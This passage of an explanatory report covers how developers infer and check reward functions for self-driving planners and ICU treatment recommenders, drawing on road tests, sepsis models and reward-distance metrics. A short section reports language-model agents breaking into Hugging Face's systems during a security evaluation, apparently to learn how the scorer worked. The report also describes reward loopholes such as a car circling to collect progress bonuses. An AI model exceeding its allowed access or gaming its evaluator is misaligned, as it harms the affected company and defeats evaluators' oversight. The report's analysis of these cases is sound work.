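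A rate that seems tiny for one vehicle can also add up across a fleet. At $10^{-7}$ per hour, 1,500 vehicles each driven 3,000 hours a year would cause about one death every two years, and a million such vehicles would cause 300 deaths a year. Even at $10^{-9}$ per hour, the million vehicles would cause three deaths a year. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a German safety conference, describes a proposal to aim for effectively no incidents in the whole fleet. The proposal starts from the premise that the established rate-based criteria do not match the incident records of mature automotive systems.

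The other main approach is to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. The Commission's regulation combines the two approaches by defining an unreasonable risk as an increase in risk over manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require performance to match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules leave much of the measurement to manufacturers. In a session report collected by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would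 explain how they define the competent driver and take care in selecting reference data.

Britain is still consulting on its own standard. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation document, lists three options from an earlier legal review: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The government favours the first. It regards this option as stricter than the third, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it. Some respondents thought the government's preferred standard was too low for machines that never get tired.

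The human benchmark also depends on whose risk the assessor counts. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018) concluded from risks accepted in other fields that the acceptable level varies with the group affected and with the share of automated vehicles on the road. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The British consultation quotes more informative figures from Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which separate the groups. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the company reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with cyclists. These figures are little guide to deaths, because that distance takes about 2.8 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour, and a fleet exactly at the Commission's limit would cause an average of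 only 0.28 deaths in that time.

A comparison based on driving behaviour could miss the error in the two-route example. The British draft's criteria include good vehicle control, anticipation of hazards, obedience to traffic rules, considerate interaction and adaptability. A vehicle could meet all of these throughout the short route and still have chosen the road with ten times the risk. The Commission's definition of the driving task likewise excludes strategic functions such as selecting waypoints. Comparing the vehicle's injuries per trip with those of careful drivers travelling between the same two places would include the effect of the route.

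Developers also can't count on a vehicle to correct such an error while it drives. Under the new UN rules, automated driving systems cannot rely on self-modifying software that learns in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If the collision weight is wrong at approval, every vehicle keeps it until the manufacturer issues an update.

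## Inferred rewards in driving and clinical treatment

A buyer needs to know how developers determine collision weights, because a wrong weight could stay in every vehicle until the next update. Planners with an inferred reward have already controlled real cars in city traffic, with a safety driver at the wheel. In intensive care, researchers have worked mostly from the records of past patients.

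### How a planner scores trajectories

DriveIRL is a planner from Motional, a developer of self-driving cars. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the first planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using this method. At each planning step, a hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then checks what would happen if the car followed each trajectory for one second and then braked firmly while the other vehicles braked hard. It discards any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one until it plans again.

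Only the scores come from human behaviour. The network's inputs include the time to a predicted collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the speed limit and the smoothness of the ride. Its training data are about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenes. If $r(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$ and $\tau^*$ is the driver's choice, training makes the following probability as high as possible across the scenes:

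$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp r(\tau)}$$

This again applies the Boltzmann rule, with the generator's candidates as the options. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted good car-following and removed lane changes from the data, so the reward's score for a lane change has no basis in the data.

The driver's exact path rarely appears among the candidates, so training treats the closest safe candidate as her choice. Without the safety condition, the closest candidate could clip a parked van the driver narrowly missed. When Phan-Minh and colleagues dropped the condition, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Removing the time-to-collision input raised it to 0.055. The simulator replayed recorded traffic that could not react to the car, so these figures are useful for comparing versions of the planner but do not predict crash rates on a road.

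### What happened on the road

In the 2022 road test on the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL without its filter drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only in zones where this was mandatory. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer comparison, which shows that such short drives establish little. The filtered version needed a safety takeover every 6.76 miles on average, so a 6.9-mile drive would have about a 36% chance of passing without one. The unfiltered version needed one every 1.43 miles, three times as often as in 2022.

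Tomov and colleagues, also at Motional, tested four planners over more than 500 miles in Las Vegas. One used a tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions and compares them using a hand-written reward. Another, TreeIRL, used the same search to propose 100 trajectories, then chose among them using a reward inferred from 1,360 hours of expert driving. The counts in the last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

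| Planner | Miles | Miles per safety takeover | Takeovers: vehicle ahead | Takeovers: cut-in | Takeovers: traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL, no filter | 64.3 | 1.43 | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The two versions of DriveIRL differ only in whether they use the filter. The filter almost eliminated takeovers when there was a vehicle ahead, but made little difference at traffic lights, which it does not check. So without the filter, the planner often gave its highest score to a trajectory that went too close to another vehicle.

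The takeovers may have come from an error in the inferred reward or from another part of the system. Tomov and colleagues found that DriveIRL's generator sometimes proposes no suitable candidate, and a bad forecast of another car's movement could also lead to a takeover. An assessor can separate these causes by replaying the moment before each takeover. If the forecast was right and a safer candidate was available, but the network scored it lower than the one it chose, the reward is at fault.

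TreeIRL's lead over DriveIRL could also have several causes. Tomov and colleagues retrained TreeIRL's scorer with different settings and used different software to smooth its trajectories. Safety drivers took over whenever they judged the driving unsafe, and later simulations showed that a substantial number of those situations would not have ended in a collision. Even so, the gap on the road was much larger than simulation suggested. In 717 detailed simulations, the front-collision rate was 0.05 for DriveIRL and 0.03 for TreeIRL, but on the road DriveIRL's takeover rate was more than twelve times TreeIRL's.

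None of this gives an injury rate. Tomov and colleagues did not use collisions as a measure in their road tests, because the safety driver should take over before one happens. Their results show how often a trained person saw a need to intervene in a car that was only keeping its lane and adjusting its speed. They cannot show how many people, if any, the planner would hurt without that person.

### Why careful driving reveals little about the weight of a crash

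Expert drivers almost never crash, so their logs contain thousands of decisions to avoid a crash and hardly any examples of the alternative. Suppose that at 10,000 recorded moments a driver could either brake, at a cost of 1, or hit the car ahead, at a cost of $w$. She brakes every time. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, the probability of that record is roughly

$$\exp\left(-10{,}000\, e^{-(w-1)}\right)$$

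The probability is practically zero for $w = 5$, 0.29 for $w = 10$, 0.9999 for $w = 20$, and indistinguishable from 1 for $w$ equal to a million. We can therefore use the logs to rule out a very low weight, but we cannot use them to distinguish 20 from a million. Training keeps raising the weight by smaller and smaller amounts, and the final value depends on when training stops or how strongly the developers penalise large weights. The vehicle with two routes needed a weight above 222,000 to choose correctly.

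Drivers reveal more when they trade a little time for a little safety. But as in the example of the two routes, such choices determine only the product of a crash's weight in the reward and its probability, and the same logs contain too few crashes to estimate that probability well.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that traffic-prediction models fail systematically in safety-critical situations because dangerous events are scarce in their training data. A planner calculates the expected penalty for a crash by multiplying the crash's weight in the reward by its predicted probability, so if both are too low, the errors compound.

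The same difficulty can affect outcomes much milder than a crash. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) infers the weights for a planner that keeps two small vehicles side by side. The human drivers were nearly always cruising, but the planner has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles, so weights fitted only to cruising would not penalize standing still. The fit also compared options at single instants, which hid effects that build up over a run, such as the vehicles spinning in place. Several of the weights in use therefore differ from the fitted ones. An assessor should ask for the weights the vehicle runs on as well as the fitted ones.

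Developers often set the penalty for a crash themselves. In TreeIRL's search, hitting a stationary car at 10 metres per second adds a penalty of 1,000 for each half-second step, as much as driving 10 metres per second below the speed limit for 500 seconds. That is large enough for a search that looks eight seconds ahead and treats its forecast as certain, but it would be far too low for weighing a tiny risk of collision against a delay, as the two-route vehicle must.

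*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains a planner to rank possible movements using both the expert's example and explicit information about collisions and leaving the road. It cites earlier evidence that distance from the expert's path does not separate safe alternatives from collision-prone ones. For example, two paths can each be half a metre from the expert's, yet only one of them hits a cyclist.

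### Takeovers and ratings as evidence

Driver takeovers provide examples of unacceptable driving without requiring a crash. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the raw logs, navigation accounted for 36% of takeovers, lane changes for 34% and obstacle avoidance for 22%. A takeover may therefore mean only that the car was about to miss a turn. Drivers also intervened too late in some cases and unnecessarily in others.

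To allow for late reactions, the program shifts the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. It adds varied copies of the driving model's own plans and trains a network to score all these candidates. In normal driving, the network learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory. For the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to score the recorded trajectory below the alternatives. The driving model then trains on the best candidate instead of the recorded trajectory, but only within those six seconds and only if the candidate scores clearly higher.

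An unnecessary takeover can still lower the score of a good plan. The two restrictions limit this harm. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the program replaced 78% of the trajectories recorded before takeovers, up from 34%, and the retrained model's success rate fell from 81.4% to 79.4%.

The main test used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real logs. The deployed model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model that imitated the drivers' corrections in 75.3%, and the model trained on the selected trajectories in 81.6%. Optimising the driving model directly against the scoring network reached only 77.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may produce trajectories unlike those the network learned from, where its scores are less reliable. If so, this is the effect of optimisation pressure described earlier, in a reward learned from real drivers. Although the takeovers happened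 on real roads, the test was simulated, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths regardless of what the model did.

Some recent driving rewards contain less human judgement than their names suggest. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model on simulated takeovers by a rule-based program that has complete information about the scene. Their reward penalises distance from that program's path and subtracts 30 at each step in which the car overlaps another road user. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a learned reward model whose training labels come from a formula for driving quality. In such cases, the assessor has to examine the rule or formula, because no passenger or driver supplied the preference.

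Other projects do use human input. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a method that refines a vehicle's safety constraints each time its user takes over. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts a driving model to individual preferences and keeps part of the original imitation training so that the model does not lose its earlier abilities. Personal ratings are a reasonable guide to comfort, but a passenger may rate a fast ride highly even when it puts pedestrians at risk.

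Ratings can also cover events that logs rarely contain. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) collects 4,021 segments, about 12 hours, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, gathering them took at least 40,000 hours of driving. Raters marked which trajectories they preferred, and a planner scores well if its trajectory is close to those. Raters can reject a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody has driven. But ranking trajectories does not reveal how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk, so these labels are a better test of how well a planner chooses trajectories in rare scenes than of the weight its reward gives to crashes.

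### Rewards inferred from intensive care

Hospital records list measurements and treatments but seldom state what the doctor was trying to achieve. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) therefore tried to infer the reward clinicians have in mind when they take patients off a ventilator and choose sedative doses. The patient's condition is the state and the treatment is the action. The program learns both the reward and a policy from stored records, without treating anyone.

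The reward typically weights features such as stable vital signs, oxygen levels and time on the ventilator, according to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study. The study also notes that the approach assumes clinicians act nearly optimally on one coherent reward and that the records cover enough of their decisions. A 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, warns that recorded treatment may not have been optimal. An intensive care record also combines the decisions of many people, who may disagree about how much discomfort an extra day of safety is worth.

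Even excellent decisions can mislead the program if the reasons for them are missing from the record. In an invented example, two patients have identical records, but one has a strong cough and the other a weak one. The doctor notices the difference at the bedside, but nobody writes it down. Taking a patient off the ventilator today saves a day, which is worth 1. If the patient's breathing then fails, the penalty is 5. The probability of failure is 5% with a strong cough and 60% with a weak one.

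| Patient | Value of coming off today | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cough | $1 - 0.05 \times 5 = 0.75$ | Take off |
| Weak cough | $1 - 0.60 \times 5 = -2$ | Keep on |

If the two types are equally common, half of the patients with this record come off the ventilator. A program that models the doctors as Boltzmann-rational therefore infers that the two options are equally good. It estimates a 5% risk of failure from the patients who came off, all of whom had strong coughs. At that risk, the options are equally good only if the penalty for a failure is $1/0.05 = 20$, four times the true value. A policy trained on this reward would keep a patient with a 10% risk on the ventilator, although taking that patient off has an expected reward of 0.5.

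The error can also go the other way. If the program used the average risk across both groups, 32.5%, it would infer a penalty of about 3.1 and take a patient with a 25% risk off the ventilator too early. More records would not help, because they would show the same even split. Hospitals could instead record the strength of the cough, or ask doctors why they treated similar-looking patients differently. They would also need to record practical reasons, such as a shortage of ventilators.

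Published evidence on inferred rewards in this field is limited. The 2022 review *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, all based on patients in US hospitals. Two of the six used inverse reinforcement learning. Studies of past records can't show whether a policy would harm a patient, because nobody received the treatment it recommended. The same is true of the simulated glucose control described earlier.

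### A treatment reward written by hand

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can lower blood pressure. Doctors treat the low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, recommends doses of both. Its developers chose the reward themselves instead of inferring what doctors wanted. The reward was positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

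This avoids mistaking a doctor's habits for her goals, but a policy learned from the records can still be wrong. Doctors give more vasopressors to patients who look sicker, and those patients die more often. If the record omits what made them look sicker, the drug can appear harmful. A reward based only on survival also gives no weight to a survivor's lasting disability. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, published in 2024, notes that developers typically train and evaluate such models with a single reward function. An assessor could therefore reasonably request a comparison under several rewards.

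In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had published a proof of concept, not a medical device. They had restricted it to decisions that doctors made relatively often, and more than two-thirds of the time it suggested an action that doctors had taken in at least 5% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but up to a third of its suggestions had less precedent. For those, few patients in the data received the suggested treatment, so there is little evidence of its effects, and any off-policy evaluation is weaker too.

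Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*, started from the hazards instead. They modelled how a treatment recommender would fit into clinical work, looked for ways it could hurt a patient, and focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. They then redesigned the model to meet safety requirements for that hazard and built a safety case for the redesigned model. A reward based on survival does not directly penalise abrupt dose changes, and the records may contain too few of them for the policy to learn that they are dangerous. The redesign addresses only this hazard, so the others still need to be analysed and designed for in the same way.

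Evidence from practising doctors is less encouraging than the early forecasts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to a model based on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) later tested AI advice on difficult sepsis cases and found no significant difference in decision quality between doctors with and without it. The study also measured how close doctors' choices were to the treatments the advice mentioned, to detect influence short of outright acceptance. It concludes that judging the quality of the advice on past records may not capture its clinical effect. Better decisions would not necessarily improve recovery either, so a hospital should not rely on the forecast fall in mortality.

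### An intrusion by language-model agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's language-model agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not establish that an inferred reward was corrupted, because the same behaviour could follow from a hand-written reward or from a goal that the agents learned despite a correct reward. According to The Decoder, METR wants further investigations into how training and deployment produce such motives.

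### How soon an error would show

Many driving errors become visible within seconds. The safety drivers in Las Vegas took over from the unfiltered DriveIRL about 45 times in 64 miles, and each time they could trace the problem to a particular manoeuvre. An error like the one in the two-route example is much harder to spot, because each trip looks normal. Its nine extra collisions per million trips would mean an expected 0.09 extra collisions in a pilot of 10,000 trips. A fleet making ten million trips a year would have about 90 extra collisions, or nearly two a week, so the error would become apparent quickly, but only through collisions that hurt people.

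Some treatment errors also show immediately. Abruptly reducing a vasopressor can lower blood pressure within minutes, while the patient is on a monitor. Death or disability is harder to trace to an error, because it may come weeks later, after many other treatments, in someone who might have died anyway. If a wrong reward raised sepsis mortality from 13% to 14%, a randomised trial would need about 18,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. Without randomisation, a hospital would also have to rule out sicker patients as the cause.

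Doctors who overrule a system's bad advice protect their patients but make the system's error harder to find, because the outcome reflects the doctor's choice. A hospital that logs only the treatment given will have no record of the dose the system recommended.

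## Checking the inferred reward before training on it

Developers can find some errors in an inferred reward before training a policy on it, even errors that would take millions of trips to show up in accident figures. More often, they train a policy and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. The policy may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is good, or behave well because the test never reaches the situations where the reward is wrong.

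Suppose people rank the long route first, waiting at home second and the short route last, but the inferred reward swaps the last two. A vehicle trained on this reward takes the long route in every test. When roadworks close the long route, it takes the short one, although people would rather wait. Comparing the reward's scores for the three options with people's ranking would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

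Developers can check a reward before training on it only if it exists separately from the policy. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the two apart so that developers can inspect, correct and reuse the reward. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models, encodes people's preferences directly in the policy's parameters, so there is no separate reward to examine. When there is one, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because a failure there can make the rest unnecessary.

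### Trajectories that people rank easily

People find it hard to put numbers on outcomes but often easy to say which of two is better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes eight sanity checks for rewards, one of which tests whether a reward ranks two outcomes the way people do. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely. They compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

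For example, if a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 50 for a collision, a drive that ends in a crash after 10 kilometres scores $100 - 50 = 50$, while the parked car scores 0.

Researchers had written all of these rewards by hand, but Knox and colleagues suggest applying the same checks to learned ones. An assessor can simulate the two trajectories, run each step through the reward network and sum the outputs with the discount factor planned for training. For a treatment planner, one trajectory might be a slow recovery and the other a smooth first day followed by death.

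The people who rank the trajectories need to see how each one ends. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches will approve a reward that sends the machine to the unsafe state and reject every reward that would work. People can easily make this mistake when they are asked to approve a list of weights or actions. Showing them finished trajectories instead avoids much of it.

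If the reward reverses a ranking on which people strongly agree, developers should stop work until they know why. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the reward is correct. A reward with a collision weight of 100,000 minutes ranks a crash far below a parked car, but that same weight made the vehicle in the two-route example take the wrong road.

### Indifference points

To find out whether a reward penalises a bad outcome heavily enough, an assessor can calculate how much risk it trades for a benefit. Knox and colleagues take a bad outcome $A$, a safe default $B$ and a good outcome $C$, and solve for the probability $p$ of success at which the gamble and the default have the same value:

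$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here $G$ is the total reward of a trajectory. With a crash as $A$, staying parked as $B$ and a successful trip as $C$, the answer gives the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. None of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 manages. Even under the most cautious of them, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver would score better than staying parked. One of the nine was written for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. TreeIRL's hand-written search reward from 2025 also gave collisions a small penalty, though its search looked only eight seconds ahead.

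Designers have a reason to set low penalties, because a learner that still drives badly may learn that the best way to avoid a heavy penalty is never to move. Knox and colleagues respond that developers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves, so an assessor should check the final value of the penalty.

In the two-route example, the inferred reward counts one collision as being as bad as 100,000 minutes of travel, but people consider it as bad as 1,000,000. To save two minutes, the inferred reward therefore allows an extra collision risk of up to $2/100{,}000$, or 1 in 50,000, while people would accept only 1 in 500,000. The short route adds a risk of about 1 in 111,000, so the vehicle takes it even though people would refuse. Developers can find this error before any trip with one interview question and one division.

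The choice of default matters because comparing driving with staying parked would miss the error. Suppose a completed trip is worth 50 minutes more than staying parked. Driving then scores higher under the inferred reward if there are fewer than about one crash per 2,000 trips, and under the true reward if there are fewer than about one per 20,000. Even the short route, with one crash per 100,000 trips, meets both standards, so both rewards rank driving above staying parked. The assessor therefore needs to test the trade-offs that the system will face.

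The same calculation works in intensive care. In the ventilator example, taking a patient off today was worth 1 and the true penalty for a failure was 5, so a failure risk of up to 20% is acceptable. The program inferred a penalty of 20, which makes only a risk of up to 5% acceptable. Asking doctors at what risk they would keep such a patient on the ventilator would reveal the difference.

Answers about tiny probabilities are less dependable because, as Mechergui and Sreedharan note, people handle probabilities badly. Converting outcomes to money gives a rough cross-check. Knox and colleagues propose expressing all outcomes in a currency. They cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. If one collision in 100 is fatal, deaths alone cost $116,000 per collision. If passengers value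 an hour at $15, the inferred weight of 100,000 minutes is worth $25,000, which is too little even before counting injuries. The true weight is worth $250,000.

The work should stop if an indifference point allows clearly more risk than people accept. Allowing less risk than people accept may also do harm, for example by keeping patients on a ventilator too long.

### Missing outcomes and loopholes

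Outcomes that a reward leaves out have no effect on its score. Knox and colleagues list outcomes that a driving reward should probably cover, including progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. An assessor can look for missing outcomes in a hand-written formula by reading its terms. If the reward is a neural network, the assessor can change one outcome in a trajectory, keep everything else the same and check whether the score changes. The feeding robot's reward network, which had no input about the food, would have failed this test because spilling the food would not have changed the score.

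The hazard list described earlier is a better starting point than interviews alone. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may not mention events they wrongly think are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. If a serious hazard on that list has no effect on the score, the developers should either add it to the reward or show that a separate safeguard covers it.

A reward can also count the same outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car, so together they may give that damage too much weight compared with injury to a pedestrian.

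Some rewards score how a goal is achieved as well as whether it is achieved. In 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues found reward terms for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a driver from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. A reward inferred from demonstrators with these habits can also favour them, so the assessor should include trajectories in which a good driver departs from them.

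A loophole is a way of earning reward without doing the job. The classic case is a machine that circles for ever, collecting a bonus for progress on each lap. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total reward of the two versions. If the original scores higher, there is probably a loophole. They describe looking for such behaviour in trained policies, but an assessor can test for familiar tricks before training. The circling car in the commute with roadworks would have failed such a test. Nobody can list every trick in advance, so finding no loopholes is only weak evidence that there are none.

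Trips that end early create a less obvious loophole. If a reward counts only the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer to commute in the second taxi.

### Held-out preferences with rare and severe cases

Testing the reward on comparisons that it did not learn from costs more, because people have to label them. It covers many more situations than a handful of imagined drives, but a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. In this invented test, a reward that counts only travel time ranks a crash after four minutes above a safe arrival after ten:

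| Type of pair | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips without a collision | 9,990 | 9,890 | 99% |
| One trip with a collision, one without | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 9,890 | 98.9% |

A reward that ranks every collision pair wrongly loses only a tenth of a percentage point in overall accuracy. The developers should therefore report severe cases separately and create enough of them to measure the error rate. If a reward ranks 10 out of 10 such pairs correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 out of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Simulated or edited clips can supply these pairs without anyone getting hurt.

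The set also needs choices between risks, such as the two routes, because a reward that underestimates the collision weight can still rank every pair of finished trips correctly. For each choice, the assessor calculates the expected reward of both options and checks whether people preferred the option with the higher one.

Even a good result applies only to situations like those tested. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) stress in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily shifts behaviour away from the test data, into situations where the reward may be wrong. An assessor can anticipate part of this shift by generating many possible trajectories for a scene, picking those with the highest inferred reward and asking people whether they are good.

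Malomgré and Simoens propose a more systematic version. Developers first check how well the data cover the possible situations. A "red team" of programs and people then searches for situations in which the reward breaks stated constraints or scores bad behaviour highly. Experts correct the flaws, and further tests check that each correction hasn't created a new problem and that the reward still gives high scores to behaviour known to be good. Their paper is a proposal with a toy illustration, so it doesn't show how many flaws the process would find in a real vehicle's reward.

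If developers refit an inferred reward after it fails on some pairs, they need new pairs to test the correction, because the reward has now been fitted to the old ones. A reward adjusted by trial and error may likewise suit only the conditions in which its designers observed the policy. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their driving rewards had adjusted them this way until the policy behaved satisfactorily.

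If the reward misranks a severe pair on which labellers agree, training should wait. For ordinary pairs, a sensible minimum is for the reward to agree with a labeller as often as two labellers agree with each other.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A distance compares two whole reward functions instead of selected cases. It should ignore differences that cannot affect behaviour, such as the 17 and $-15$ on the school street.

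Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes potential shaping. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random from a broad sample. A bonus that shaping attaches to a state appears in the original reward and, with the opposite sign, in the average, so it cancels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

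Random pairs of states include impossible steps, such as a car jumping from the ring road to the school street. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes the use of these steps because a learned reward was not trained on them and may give them meaningless scores. It proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the environment's transition probabilities to choose the next states in the average. Gleave and colleagues included impossible steps deliberately, because they might become possible where the system is deployed. Research on missing transitions has continued, as in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

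STARC distances go further and remove the effects of both potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. For each of the two rewards being compared, the version that Skalse and Abate use finds the reward with the smallest sum of squares that these changes can produce, then divides it by its length. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

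The three options from the start of this section give a small example. Each morning the vehicle chooses the long route, waiting or the short route, and the next morning it is back where it started. The true rewards are $(2, 1, 0)$ and the inferred ones are $(2, 0, 1)$. With only one state, shaping can do no more than add the same number to every option, so the smallest version of each reward is what remains after subtracting its average. This gives $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, both of length $\sqrt 2$. The distance is

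$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{(1,0,-1) - (1,-1,0)}{\sqrt 2} \right\rVert = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{(0,1,-1)}{\sqrt 2} \right\rVert = 0.5$$

The two rewards have the same best option, so a test of the trained policy would find no fault, but the distance is large.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. Soundness means that there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the inferred reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

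$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\Big)\,d$$

If the distance is small enough, therefore, switching to any policy that scores at least as high on the inferred reward loses little true reward. In the example, suppose the vehicle chooses randomly between the long route and waiting, with equal chances. It earns an average of 1 a day on the inferred reward and 1.5 on the true one. Always taking the short route also earns 1 on the inferred reward, but 0 on the true one. Training could make this switch without lowering the inferred reward, and the true reward would fall by 75% of its possible range.

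The constant $U$ depends on the environment and may be large. Here it must be at least 1.5, so a distance of 0.1 does not guarantee a loss of at most 10%. Completeness is the reverse guarantee that, for any two rewards, some such change of policy causes a loss of at least the product of another constant, the range and the distance. A large distance therefore always means that a loss is possible, though training may never make that particular change.

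EPIC has neither property in this sense. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, but the limit is the EPIC distance multiplied by $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ measures how poorly the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make. With 32 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a uniform sample, $K$ can reach 4,096, which makes the factor in front of $\lVert R\rVert_2$ about 1.3 million. Skalse and colleagues know of no proven limit for DARD, and they give an example in which rewards on impossible transitions still affect the DARD distance.

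Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments of this size, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the equivalent STARC distance. Measuring length differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

Larger environments require estimates from samples, which can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others. The estimates here are halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1:

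| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.45 |
| Extra reward for approaching a second target | Small | 0.63 |
| Random reward | About 0.71 | 0.69 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1 | 0.85 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly, but their values are inaccurate because random errors add up instead of cancelling. To interpret these values, an assessor can also measure the distances from the original reward to a shaped copy and a reversed copy of it. If another reward is no further from the original than the shaped copy is, the estimate shows no difference between that reward and the original.

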